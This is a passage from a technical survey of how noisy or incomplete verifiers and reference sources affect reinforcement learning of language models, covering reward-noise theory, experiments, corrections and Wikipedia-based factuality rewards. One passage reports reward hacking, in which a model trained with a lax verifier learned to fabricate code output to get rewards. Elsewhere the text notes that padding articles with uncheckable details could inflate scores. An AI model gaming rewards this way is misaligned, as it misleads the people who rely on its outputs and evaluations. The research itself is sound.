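$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

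where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong responses die out. When it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and when it is negative, they take over. Errors change the speed of learning but not the destination as long as *J* stays above zero, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with *J* = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

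Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems and flipping the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% at *J* = 0.7, and 13.4% at *J* = 0. At *J* = −0.1 it solved almost none. Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The claim about where learning ends up is less secure, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and the researchers say they are agnostic about where those runs would have ended.

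Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance of reversed rewards in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed every reward for a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers received 1 and correct answers received 0. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were accurate. The model failed to learn only when they reversed half of the rewards, which is where *J* reaches zero.

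Lv and colleagues suspected that responses with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To check, they ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the responses became too long to finish. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the model acquired earlier, so it can work without every answer being graded correctly.

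Rad and colleagues compared a strict and a lenient verifier, both with a *J* of 0.3. The strict one rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model trained with it solved 16.0% of the problems. The lenient one accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones, and the model trained with it solved 14.6%. The difference is small, and their equation suggests that it depends on how good the model is. With *J* fixed, only σ differs between the two verifiers. A strict verifier rarely rewards a weak model, so σ is small, and dividing by it makes the updates large. For a model that is right 13% of the time, the equation predicts that it learns more than twice as fast with the strict verifier. The learning speeds are equal at 50%, and above that the model learns faster with the lenient one.

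The better argument for strictness is that a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Training with a verifier that accepted anything containing "python" reduced the accuracy of both of Egashira and colleagues' models to almost zero. The Qwen model had learned to write code and make up its output. Rejecting a correct answer never rewards a wrong one, so someone who cares only about how often the model is right can reasonably prefer a verifier that sometimes rejects "Jicheng" to one that a model can exploit.

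But *J* uses one false-negative rate for all correct answers. In the three-option example, the verifier rejects a quarter of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so *J* is 0.75. The theory predicts that wrong answers will die out, and they do. It cannot register that the verifier always accepts one correct answer and never accepts the other. Under the update in the table, the ratio of the second to the first shrinks over training time *t* by a factor of

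$$e^{-\eta\,(a_1 - a_2)\,t}$$

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the verifier's chances of accepting each answer. Random errors hit both answers equally, so the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same. If the verifier always accepts one answer and accepts the other half the time, the second still disappears, only more slowly. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues made the verifier reject a particular kind of correct answer, so their results don't bear on this loss.

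Research on weak unit tests has found a similar problem with averages. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real test suites that passed some faulty programs. As the theory predicts for a positive *J*, faulty programs did not become more common. But nearly half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

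### Limits to the tolerance

Gupta and Joshi's survey lists several exceptions to the optimistic results, even for overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level (*J* = 0.4). Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning.

The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole questions or individual responses. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on individual responses only to slow training. Another team, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that errors on individual responses did more harm. Reversing all rewards for up to 15% of questions kept the best score within 2 points of that from training with accurate rewards, while reversing only 10% of individual responses lowered the best score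 by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. Verifier errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model, and training longer doesn't help. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives this result, and Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from an unusual setup, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points.

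A KL penalty does little to protect unlisted answers. If the penalty has weight β, the policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the original ratio of unlisted to listed answers by *e*^(−1/β). With β = 0.1, unlisted answers become about 22,000 times rarer relative to listed ones.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power can make up for a poor verifier. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with random errors in the rewards, and varied the number of responses per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more responses. This is evidence that more computing power does not make up for a poor verifier, although the theory is about training for longer rather than generating more responses at each step.

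Rejecting correct answers can also do more harm when the verifier makes other errors. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted anything containing "Certainly", OLMo's accuracy levelled off at 54.3%. When the verifier also rejected everything in English, OLMo collapsed completely. Under the same verifier, Qwen only learned more slowly, because it had switched to Chinese and no longer wrote "Certainly".

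Most of the evidence for tolerance of faulty rewards comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from accurate ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. One possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, high accuracy on that test after training with faulty rewards is weak evidence of how much the faults matter.

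### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can try to undo their effect. Gupta and Joshi describe two such corrections by Cai and colleagues (2025). The first, called the backward correction, requires both rates. The standard way to make the reward right on average is to replace *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. In the three-option example these are 0 and 0.25, so an accepted answer earns 1.33 and a rejected one earns 0. Since the verifier accepts three quarters of correct answers, their average reward is 0.75 × 1.33 = 1, as it should be. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after that step.

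The correction gets the average reward right but distributes it incorrectly among the correct answers. "Peking" receives 1.33 every time and "Jicheng" still receives 0, so "Peking" gets the reward that "Jicheng" missed. The correction would work if the verifier had the same one-in-four chance of rejecting every correct answer. Statisticians call such errors class-conditional, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An incomplete key violates this assumption because whether it rejects a correct answer depends entirely on which answer it is.

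The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. One weighting that uses only this rate gives accepted responses a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ⁻), which here are +0.25 and −0.75. These weights average zero over all correct responses and −0.75 over wrong ones, so on average training pushes down wrong responses and leaves correct ones alone. But the verifier always rejects "Jicheng", so that answer gets −0.75 every time, just as a wrong answer does.

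Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. If that model uses the same key, it will also reject "Jicheng", and the estimate will leave out false negatives caused by answers missing from the key.

The corrections do help with other errors. When the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, and with real verifiers the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Without correction, the faulty rewards also damaged abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on a school science test. But when Zhu and Kang trained a model on its own wrong answers, the forward correction failed even though they supplied the true error rates.

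The correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite also suggests that real errors depend on the question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this correlation by scoring each response with four rule-based checkers, ranging from exact text matching to one that treats percentages and decimals as equal. It then compared the variation in errors between questions with the variation among responses to the same question. About half of the variation was between questions, but almost none would be if errors were independent. Besides difficulty, a possible cause is that the model gives the same answer several times in a group, and the verifier rejects every repetition if the key lacks that answer.

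Training only on accepted responses still makes the unlisted answer less likely, because probabilities add up to one, and making "Peking" more likely leaves less for everything else. On average, rewards of 1 and 0 push the policy in the same direction whether or not the group's mean reward is subtracted first.

Training only on rejections, the opposite approach, would make the problem worse. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* uses this approach for verifiers whose rejections are nearly always right. It found that close to 100% of rejected responses were wrong when a language model checked its own answers. In the three-option example, the figure is 86%, since one in seven rejected responses gives the unlisted correct answer.

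### Rare answers fade under a perfect verifier too

An answer can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to the reference. Rad and colleagues show that when a question has several correct answers, standard GRPO favours whichever the model already gives most often, even if the verifier accepts all of them. This happens because the update includes a factor π, the answer's probability. When the update applies to the logits, an answer three times as probable as another gets three times the increase, which widens its lead. In the long run, the most common correct answer replaces the others.

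The three-option example can separate this effect from the effect of a missing entry. The rarer correct answer starts at a probability of 10%, and the table shows its probability when wrong answers have fallen to 2%.

| Update | Verifier accepts both correct answers | Verifier rejects the rarer one |
|---|---|---|
| Changes probabilities directly (limited steps) | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| Changes logits (standard) | 5.4% | 1.2% |

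With limited steps, a perfect verifier preserves the balance between the two correct answers, so the missing entry causes all of the rarer answer's decline. With standard updates, the rarer answer falls from 10% to 5.4% even when the verifier accepts it, and to 1.2% when its entry is missing. A decline in unusual answers after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the reference was incomplete.

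The two effects can also work against each other. If the model prefers the unlisted answer, training with a complete key would strengthen that preference, while training with an incomplete key gradually replaces the answer with a less common one. Losing a preferred answer this way would be much clearer evidence against the reference.

Egashira and colleagues' results contain some hints that training reduces variety even with a perfect verifier. Before training, Qwen solved 93.8% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts. After training with accurate rewards, it solved 91.0%, although its accuracy on a single attempt had risen sharply. But the comparison depends on how much randomness the untrained model uses. With a more random setting, the untrained model solved only 86.2%, so training would count as an improvement. OLMo improved under both settings. Each sum has only one correct answer,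 so these figures measure how many questions a model can solve, not how many different correct answers it can give.

None of the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's table removes rare correct answers from an answer key and trains a model on the rest. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would take questions with several known answers, train one model on the full key and another on a key with some answers deleted, and count how often each model gives the deleted answers, both on the training questions and on new ones. The model trained on the full key is needed for comparison because it will probably lose some of the rare answers too.

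## How much true knowledge encyclopedias and knowledge bases lack

Gaps are fairly uncommon in mathematics answer keys. Zhu and Kang found a valid answer missing for 9.0% of the problems they examined. Encyclopedias and knowledge bases leave out far more, but how much more is hard to establish because researchers can't count missing entries directly. They either estimate the number from patterns in the existing entries or check what language models write against the reference. The second method gives figures closer to the gaps that affect a verifier in practice, but some of the unlisted claims are false.

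### Coverage depends on the question

Razniewski and colleagues write coverage as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\sigma(K)|}{|\sigma(K^i)|}$$

where *K* is the actual knowledge base, *K*ⁱ is the ideal base with every true statement, and σ picks out the statements of interest, such as Marie Curie's awards. Their example base lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. Curie received 37, so the base covers about 5.4% of them. It also covers a third of her citizenships and her only birthplace. An average over the whole base would hide these differences, yet they matter to a verifier, which can safely reject an unlisted birthplace but not an unlisted award.

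Some relations have no definite total of true answers against which to measure completeness. Albert Einstein played the violin and may also have liked walks and chocolate, but there is no definite number of hobbies he had. The number of islands in a country depends on whether rocks count. Razniewski and colleagues therefore limit the idea of completeness to well-defined sets, such as the members of the United Nations or a country's mountains above 1,000 metres. Much of what people and models write in prose falls outside such sets.

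### Estimating the size of a class

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond. In the survey's example, a biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish she catches have marks. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, seven fish are about 40% of the population, so the pond holds about 17. (In the example it actually holds 18.)

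This method, called mark and recapture, needs samples from the world. Drawing entities from a knowledge base twice would only estimate the size of the base. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, found a way round this for Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers and automated scripts edit. They treat each edit as a sample from the world, on the reasoning that an editor who adds a fact about a painter has come across that painter somewhere. One of their estimators, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the true size of a class at

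$$\hat N = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/n}$$

where *D* is the number of entities of that class in the base, *n* is the number of observations in a sample of edits, and *f*₁ is the number of entities that appear in the sample exactly once.

Suppose Wikidata has 1,000 painters of some school, and a month of edits contains 400 observations of them, including 100 of painters who appear only once. The estimated total is 1,000 / (1 − 100/400), or about 1,333 painters, so estimated coverage is 75%. If every observation were of a different painter, the denominator would be zero and the estimate infinite, because the sample would give no sign of a limit on the number of painters. If every painter in the sample appeared at least twice, the estimate would be 1,000 and the class would look complete.

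The estimated coverage is 1 − *f*₁/*n*. Here *f*₁/*n* estimates the probability that the next observation will be of something new, but the formula treats it as the share of entities still missing. If editors rarely come across the missing painters, there will be more of them than the formula estimates. Obscure entities are the most likely to be missing, so a high estimate of coverage may be too high.

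In tests on Wikidata, the estimators converged on the true size for five of eight classes. When someone uploads a large batch, many entities appear only once, which raises *f*₁ sharply and makes some estimators overshoot. Paid crowd workers who list many entities at once cause the same problem, and one remedy is to cap each worker's new entities at two standard deviations above the average. This cap helped the estimate for countries recognised by the United Nations converge sooner, but it made less visible difference for US states, which one person can easily list at once. Luggen and colleagues suggest watching the estimate as the class grows, because a stable estimate is a sign that the class is nearly complete.

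If nobody is adding to a knowledge base, there are no edits to sample, but the numbers already in it may help estimate how much is missing. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real collections begin with 1 and about 18% with 2. If too few of the city populations in a knowledge base begin with 1, one can calculate the smallest number of cities that would have to be added to restore the pattern. At least that many cities are missing, provided the real populations follow the law.

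Razniewski and colleagues concede that all these tests are hard to judge, because researchers know the true size of very few classes.

### Checking whether one list is complete

To determine whether it can reject a particular claim about Curie, a verifier needs information on whether the list for this person and this relation is complete. The size of a class doesn't provide that information.

Text sometimes gives the total directly, as in "Curie won 37 awards in her lifetime". One team that Razniewski and colleagues cite wrote 30 text patterns to find statements of how many children a person had, and more than 90% of the numbers they extracted were right. Of the 86,200 people in Wikidata for whom they obtained a count, only 2.65% had all their children listed, so a verifier that rejected unlisted children would be relying on an incomplete list for more than 97% of these people. However, someone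 has to write new patterns for every relation. Asking a language model for the number is easier, but the best entry in a 2023 contest, which used GPT-4, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 69% for numbers of children and of television episodes.

Where no text gives a total, indirect signals may help. One can assume that a list is complete if its subject is popular, as measured by the length of their Wikipedia article, or if the list hasn't changed over recent editions of the knowledge base. Popularity was a reliable signal, but it missed many complete lists that belong to people with short articles. Another team had crowd workers establish which lists were complete, then had a program learn rules that combined the signals. It reached an F1 of 90% to 100% on nine of ten relations, though some of these, such as birthplace and gender, were easy because almost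 any listed value is the whole list. The exception was spouses, where it remained hard to tell whether someone had been married more often than the base recorded.

### Positions between the closed and open worlds

The partial completeness assumption, the compromise mentioned earlier, treats a list as complete if it contains at least one value. It needs no extra data. A completeness assertion is more selective. It is a note that one specific list is complete, such as the list of students Curie advised. Some lists on Wikipedia and the film database IMDb already have such notes.

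The table applies these rules to Curie. The knowledge base lists her Polish citizenship and eight students, but no children. Someone has marked the list of students as complete.

| Claim | Truth | Closed world | Partial completeness | Completeness assertion | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a French citizen | True | False | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| She was an Australian citizen | False | False | False | Unknown | Unknown |
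| Irène was her daughter | True | False | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| She advised Louis de Broglie | False | False | False | False | Unknown |

Assuming partial completeness avoids the mistake about Irène because the list of children is empty. It would still lead to wrongly rejecting the French citizenship and 35 of Curie's 37 awards. A list with one entry can therefore cause more errors than an empty one, as with the answer keys in reinforcement learning.

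Completeness assertions avoid these mistakes, but someone has to write them, and they go out of date. A complete list of physics laureates becomes incomplete each October, when the new winners join it. A stated total also helps. If a verifier has a total of 37 awards but a list of only two, it can at least tell that a third award's absence from the list is no reason to reject it.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

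These methods compare a reference with the world, but for a verifier it matters how much of a model's correct output the reference contains. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) measured something close to this. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without looking anything up. It marked links in the article, wrote articles on the linked subjects, and repeated the process until it had about a million articles. After the first article, the subjects came from the model's own links, so the collection isn't limited to questions that already have an answer in a test's answer key.

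They drew 1,000 of these articles at random. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each generated article, compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient evidence".

The third label is hard to apply consistently because language models tend to treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence just doesn't address it. The instructions therefore allow "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the claim gives 1920 as a school's founding year and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris, the verdict must be "insufficient". A program also searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict when it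 finds one. It changed 2.3% of the initial refutations. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts, a third of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of them. Agreement was lowest for refutations, at 81.8%.

On the 567 subjects, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecidable. The accuracy one reports depends almost entirely on what one does with the undecidable claims:

| Treatment of undecidable claims | Reported as correct | Reported as wrong |
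|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Leave them out | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Count them as wrong, along with every claim about subjects that Wikipedia lacks | 38.8% | 61.2% |

A verifier that could only label claims supported or wrong would produce the first row. About 96% of the claims it rejected would be ones the Wikipedia article didn't address. A verifier that also treated Wikipedia's list of subjects as complete would produce the last row, where contradictions account for less than one percentage point of the 61%.

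Leaving out undecidable claims would let a model score close to 100% by filling its articles with details that nobody can check.

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and conclude that such tests overstate how reliable models are. The comparison is shaky because every MMLU question has a marked answer, so a correct choice always gets credit. A correct claim about a school's curriculum gets none if the Wikipedia article doesn't discuss the curriculum.

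The 30.5% also overstates what Wikipedia as a whole leaves out. The judge saw only the article about the subject, and a fact missing from a scientist's article may appear in the article about her laboratory. The judge also gave some undecidable verdicts by mistake, although the annotator agreed with 93.9% of the undecidable verdicts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of how often models make things up, scores long answers much as the first row does. Bang and colleagues generated 250 questions from Wikipedia pages and checked each claim in the models' answers against Wikipedia alone. GPT-4o did best of the 13 models, with 71.0% of its claims supported, and the lowest figure was 38.1%. Bang and colleagues deliberately excluded other websites. They define this kind of hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, and they assume that this data includes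 Wikipedia. But the data also includes many other sources, so a claim missing from Wikipedia may still be consistent with it. GPT-4o's remaining 29% includes both false claims and true ones that Wikipedia lacks, and the score doesn't separate them.

Bang and colleagues' short questions suit a two-way verdict better. A model wrote each question from a passage that contains the answer, and 97.2% of the answer keys in a checked subset were right. They count an "unverifiable" short answer as a hallucination, which is reasonable when the passage answers the question.

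### Coverage falls as subjects become obscure

Saeed and Razniewski also sampled articles by how many links separate them from Vannevar Bush. The table gives their results for 200 articles at each distance. The verdicts cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Links from the start | Subjects in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
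| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The paper reports that the share of supported claims falls 38 points, from 94.0% to 56.0%, but the 94.0% comes from only ten articles at a distance of one link. Measured from a distance of two links, the fall is 29 points, which is still large.

Even the best-maintained articles have gaps. GPT-5-mini wrote its own versions of 1,000 of the most-edited articles on English Wikipedia, and 13.3% of the claims in them could be neither confirmed nor refuted using Wikipedia.

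Saeed and Razniewski had two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, build smaller encyclopedias from the same starting point. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Llama's claims on those shared subjects, but 64.5% on a separate sample of Llama's own subjects. For GPT-5-mini, the figure fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. Among the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute, the share that was correct fell by at most 1.1 points for any model. A verifier that counts every unsupported claim as wrong would therefore lower a model's score for writing about less familiar subjects, and training on its verdicts would favour familiar ones.

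For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, Saeed and Razniewski looked for evidence on 133 approved websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites, journals and news agencies. They found usable evidence for 311 subjects. It supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The other 122 subjects had no usable evidence, so these figures probably describe the better-documented subjects among those Wikipedia lacks.

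### How many undecidable claims are false

Some of these undecidable claims may be false rather than true but unlisted. Saeed and Razniewski come close to overlooking this when they infer from the steady 1% refutation rate that the model does not assert more falsehoods as subjects become more obscure. The inference is weak because the judge can refute a false claim only if the evidence covers the same point. Suppose the model invents a minor prize for a little-known chemist. If her Wikipedia article doesn't mention prizes, the claim is undecidable. Even if the article lists some, it almost certainly doesn't state that she never won this one. Reference works contain very few negative statements, so contradictions arise mainly where only one value is possible, such as a birth year.

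If Wikipedia articles contradict a share *d* of the model's false claims, and 1.2% of all its claims are refuted, then 1.2% / *d* of its claims are false. If articles contradict half of the false claims, only 2.4% of all claims are false, and nearly all the undecidable ones are true. If they contradict one in ten, 12% are false, and if they contradict one in 26, about 31% are false, which would make every undecidable claim false. LLMpedia does not measure *d*. It could also shrink as articles get shorter, and then the refuted share could stay at 1% while the model made more and more mistakes.

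In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) are more cautious. They describe the undecidable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell" and warn that some of the subjects may not exist.

Checking sources beyond Wikipedia settles some of these claims. In the companion paper's example, the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. The approved websites then supported five of those six, which were correct claims that the Wikipedia article lacked. A single article picked for a demonstration can't establish how often this happens.

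A related project provides better evidence. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, by asking GPT-5.1 for facts about Vannevar Bush, then about everything mentioned in those facts, and so on. It contains 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. Human evaluators compared 200 statements with web search results and found direct support for 94.5%. Another 2.5% were consistent with the results but didn't appear in them, 1.0% were implausible and 2.0% were false. An AI agent with web search gave similar figures for 1,000 statements. The 94.5% doesn't apply to LLMpedia, because GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini and an open web search also turns up unreliable pages. But it does suggest that when a strong model's claim is missing from one reference, the reason is more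 often that the reference is incomplete than that the model is wrong.

### Entities that no database lists

Hu and colleagues also checked whether 1,000 randomly chosen entities from GPTKB 2.0 were in Wikidata, and 36.8% were not. Most of the missing entities are obscure. 62.5% of them appear in GPTKB 2.0 only once, and 89% appear at most four times. But 83.6% of all entities in GPTKB 2.0 appear fewer than five times. Together, these figures imply that Wikidata lacks about 39% of the entities that appear fewer than five times and still lacks about 25% of those that appear more often.

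The model might have invented an entity that Wikidata lacks, so Hu and colleagues had people search the web for the missing entities. The searchers could verify 90.5% of them. Another 4.9% seemed plausible but could not be confirmed, and 4.6% had no supporting evidence. In the model's whole knowledge base, 96% of entities were verifiable and 2% had no support, so missing entities are more likely to be invented, but the risk is still low.

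These results suggest that a verifier that rejected every entity missing from Wikidata would accept 632 of the 1,000 sampled entities and reject 368. About 333 of the rejected entities are real, so around 90% of the rejections would be mistaken. If all 632 accepted entities are real, the sample contains about 965 real entities, and the false-negative rate is 333 out of 965, or about 35%.

The survey, LLMpedia and GPTKB 2.0 all come from groups that include Simon Razniewski, so a comparison with independent work is useful. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked up the people, places and organisations in short summaries of news articles. They used FActScore, a program that splits a text into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and found Wikipedia entries for 55.2% of the entities in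 one collection and 45% in another. Only 35.9% of the entities in the first collection matched an entry in Wikidata.

These figures are lower than Hu and colleagues' 63%, even though news stories should feature better-known subjects. Matching errors are a likely reason. Qi and colleagues built their first collection by adding Wikidata descriptions to summaries, so Wikidata must have had entries for the entities described. The percentages therefore measure how often a typical lookup succeeds, and they understate the share of entities the reference contains.

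Failed lookups made the verdicts much worse. A small Llama model had to decide whether each summary matched its article, added something true or added something false. Its F1 score was 0.46 with entity descriptions written by GPT-4o as evidence, but 0.31 with descriptions from Wikidata, about the same as random guessing. In a check of 50 of GPT-4o's descriptions, 94% were accurate. Some of the errors were fabricated details about people and organisations, which can include those that a database is likely to lack. Others described the wrong period, such as a description of Donald Trump as president for a story from 2016.

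In one part of HalluLens, absence from a database is good evidence that something doesn't exist. Bang and colleagues made up names by swapping words between real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then confirmed that the new names were not in a taxonomic database or a list of 250,000 medicines. They also had models invent businesses, events and products, and searched the web to make sure nothing by those names existed. Any information a model gives about such a name counts as a hallucination. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the mixed names as real, compared with 11.5% for Llama-3.1-405B.

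The closed-world assumption works here because randomly combined names hardly ever belong to real species, so a name missing from the database is almost certainly fictitious. By contrast, when GPT-5.1 produced names while listing facts, about nine in ten of those missing from Wikidata turned out to be real. A verifier that only looks up the name gets the same result in both cases.

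## Rewards for factual claims found in Wikipedia

Developers have begun to train models with rewards that depend on whether Wikipedia or the web supports what a model writes. Some of these rewards treat a true but undocumented claim like a false claim, and at least one reward treats it like a documented claim.

### From a biography to a score

Most of these rewards descend from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the accuracy of long texts such as biographies. A language model splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. A search program then fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model judges whether they support each claim. If they support *S* of the *T* claims, the score is

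$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

A claim that the passages don't address lowers this score as much as a claim they contradict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of evidence matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and several retrained versions of it write biographies, then checked each claim against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

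The untrained model made about 28 claims per biography. Web pages supported 12 of them, and the Wikipedia article supported 5.5. Allowing for overlap, web pages supported about 7 of the 22 claims that the article didn't, or roughly 30%. Some of those seven are probably matching errors, since human annotators confirmed only 78% of the article-based rejections they checked. Web pages can also be wrong.

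Researchers soon began using FActScore to train models. An early method, FactTune, ranked a model's responses by score and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. More recent systems compute a reward for each new response during reinforcement learning.

### What four sentences earn

Suppose someone asks a model where Clara Voss, an invented botanist, was born. The model reasons as follows and gives "Linz" as its final answer.

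1. Voss studied in Vienna. (True and well documented.)
2. She directed the botanical garden in Graz. (True and well documented.)
3. She taught Josef Hartl. (True, but no document mentions it.)
4. She was born in Linz. (False. Her Wikipedia article gives Salzburg.)

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, aim to stop reasoning models from inventing things when a question goes beyond what they know. Their reward has three parts:

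$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format part is +1 or −1. The answer part is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal such as "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. The fact part is the FActScore of the reasoning. According to Amatya and colleagues, it applies only when the final answer is wrong and not a refusal.

The response about Voss therefore earns 1 − 1 + 2/4 = 0.5. It would earn 0.75 if Wikipedia mentioned Hartl, and 0.67 if the model had left him out. Replacing the sentence about Hartl with a false one would leave the reward at 0.5. If the final answer had been "Salzburg", the reward would have been 3 whatever the reasoning contained, so KnowRL penalises undocumented claims only in responses that end in a wrong answer.

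In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which gives one verdict on the whole response:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved documents do not contradict the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The evidence comes from the web, not just Wikipedia. The researchers stored up to ten pages for each question, and during training a program picks the eight most relevant passages for a language model to compare with the response. The paper defines a correct response as one that the evidence fully supports. But the verifier's instructions call for a score of 1 even when a response contains information that isn't in the documents, provided nothing in the response contradicts them.

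Under this rule, the response about Voss earns 0 because it wrongly says she was born in Linz. If the model corrects her birthplace, the response earns 1 whether or not it includes the sentence about Hartl. It would also earn 1 with the error if none of the retrieved passages gave her birthplace.

CorVer, which Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Math and Code*, doesn't judge whether a passage supports a claim. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Clara Voss" and "Vienna". An index then counts how often their words occur near each other in a copy of Wikipedia. The count *c* determines the sentence's reward:

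$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & c = 0 \\ -0.1 & 1 \le c \le 4 \\ 0 & 5 \le c \le 19 \\ +0.1 & c \ge 20 \end{cases}$$

A sentence also gets 0 if the program finds no usable pair or the count fails. But if the count works and finds no occurrences, the sentence gets −0.2. If the four pairs in the example occur 60, 25, 0 and 0 times, the sentences get +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, so the true sentence about Hartl gets the same reward as the false one about Linz.

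A fact that Wikipedia states only once or twice may also get −0.1. The count ignores how the two things are related, so "born in Linz" would earn +0.1 if Voss had often exhibited there. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence gives the wrong date and game number for the Philadelphia Flyers' decisive 1975 win over the Buffalo Sabres, but still earns +0.1 because the extracted words occur together more than 16,000 times.

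CorVer adds these small rewards to much larger ones for the whole response, which are normally +2 for a correct final answer or −1 for any other, and +1 for the right format. If half of the sixteen responses to a question are correct, the mean reward is about 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. In a correct response, the sentence about Hartl then gets an advantage of about +0.87 and a well-documented sentence gets +1.07, so training reinforces both.

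If all sixteen responses are correct, they all get the same answer reward, so it cancels out. The sentence about Hartl has the lowest possible corpus reward, so its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. All sixteen responses are probably correct fairly often, because Fan and colleagues deliberately included questions that one of their models had already mastered.

### Missing evidence and contradiction

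A reward can also give missing evidence its own value. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) introduces FSPO, which gives a reasoning sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The table compares the four rewards.

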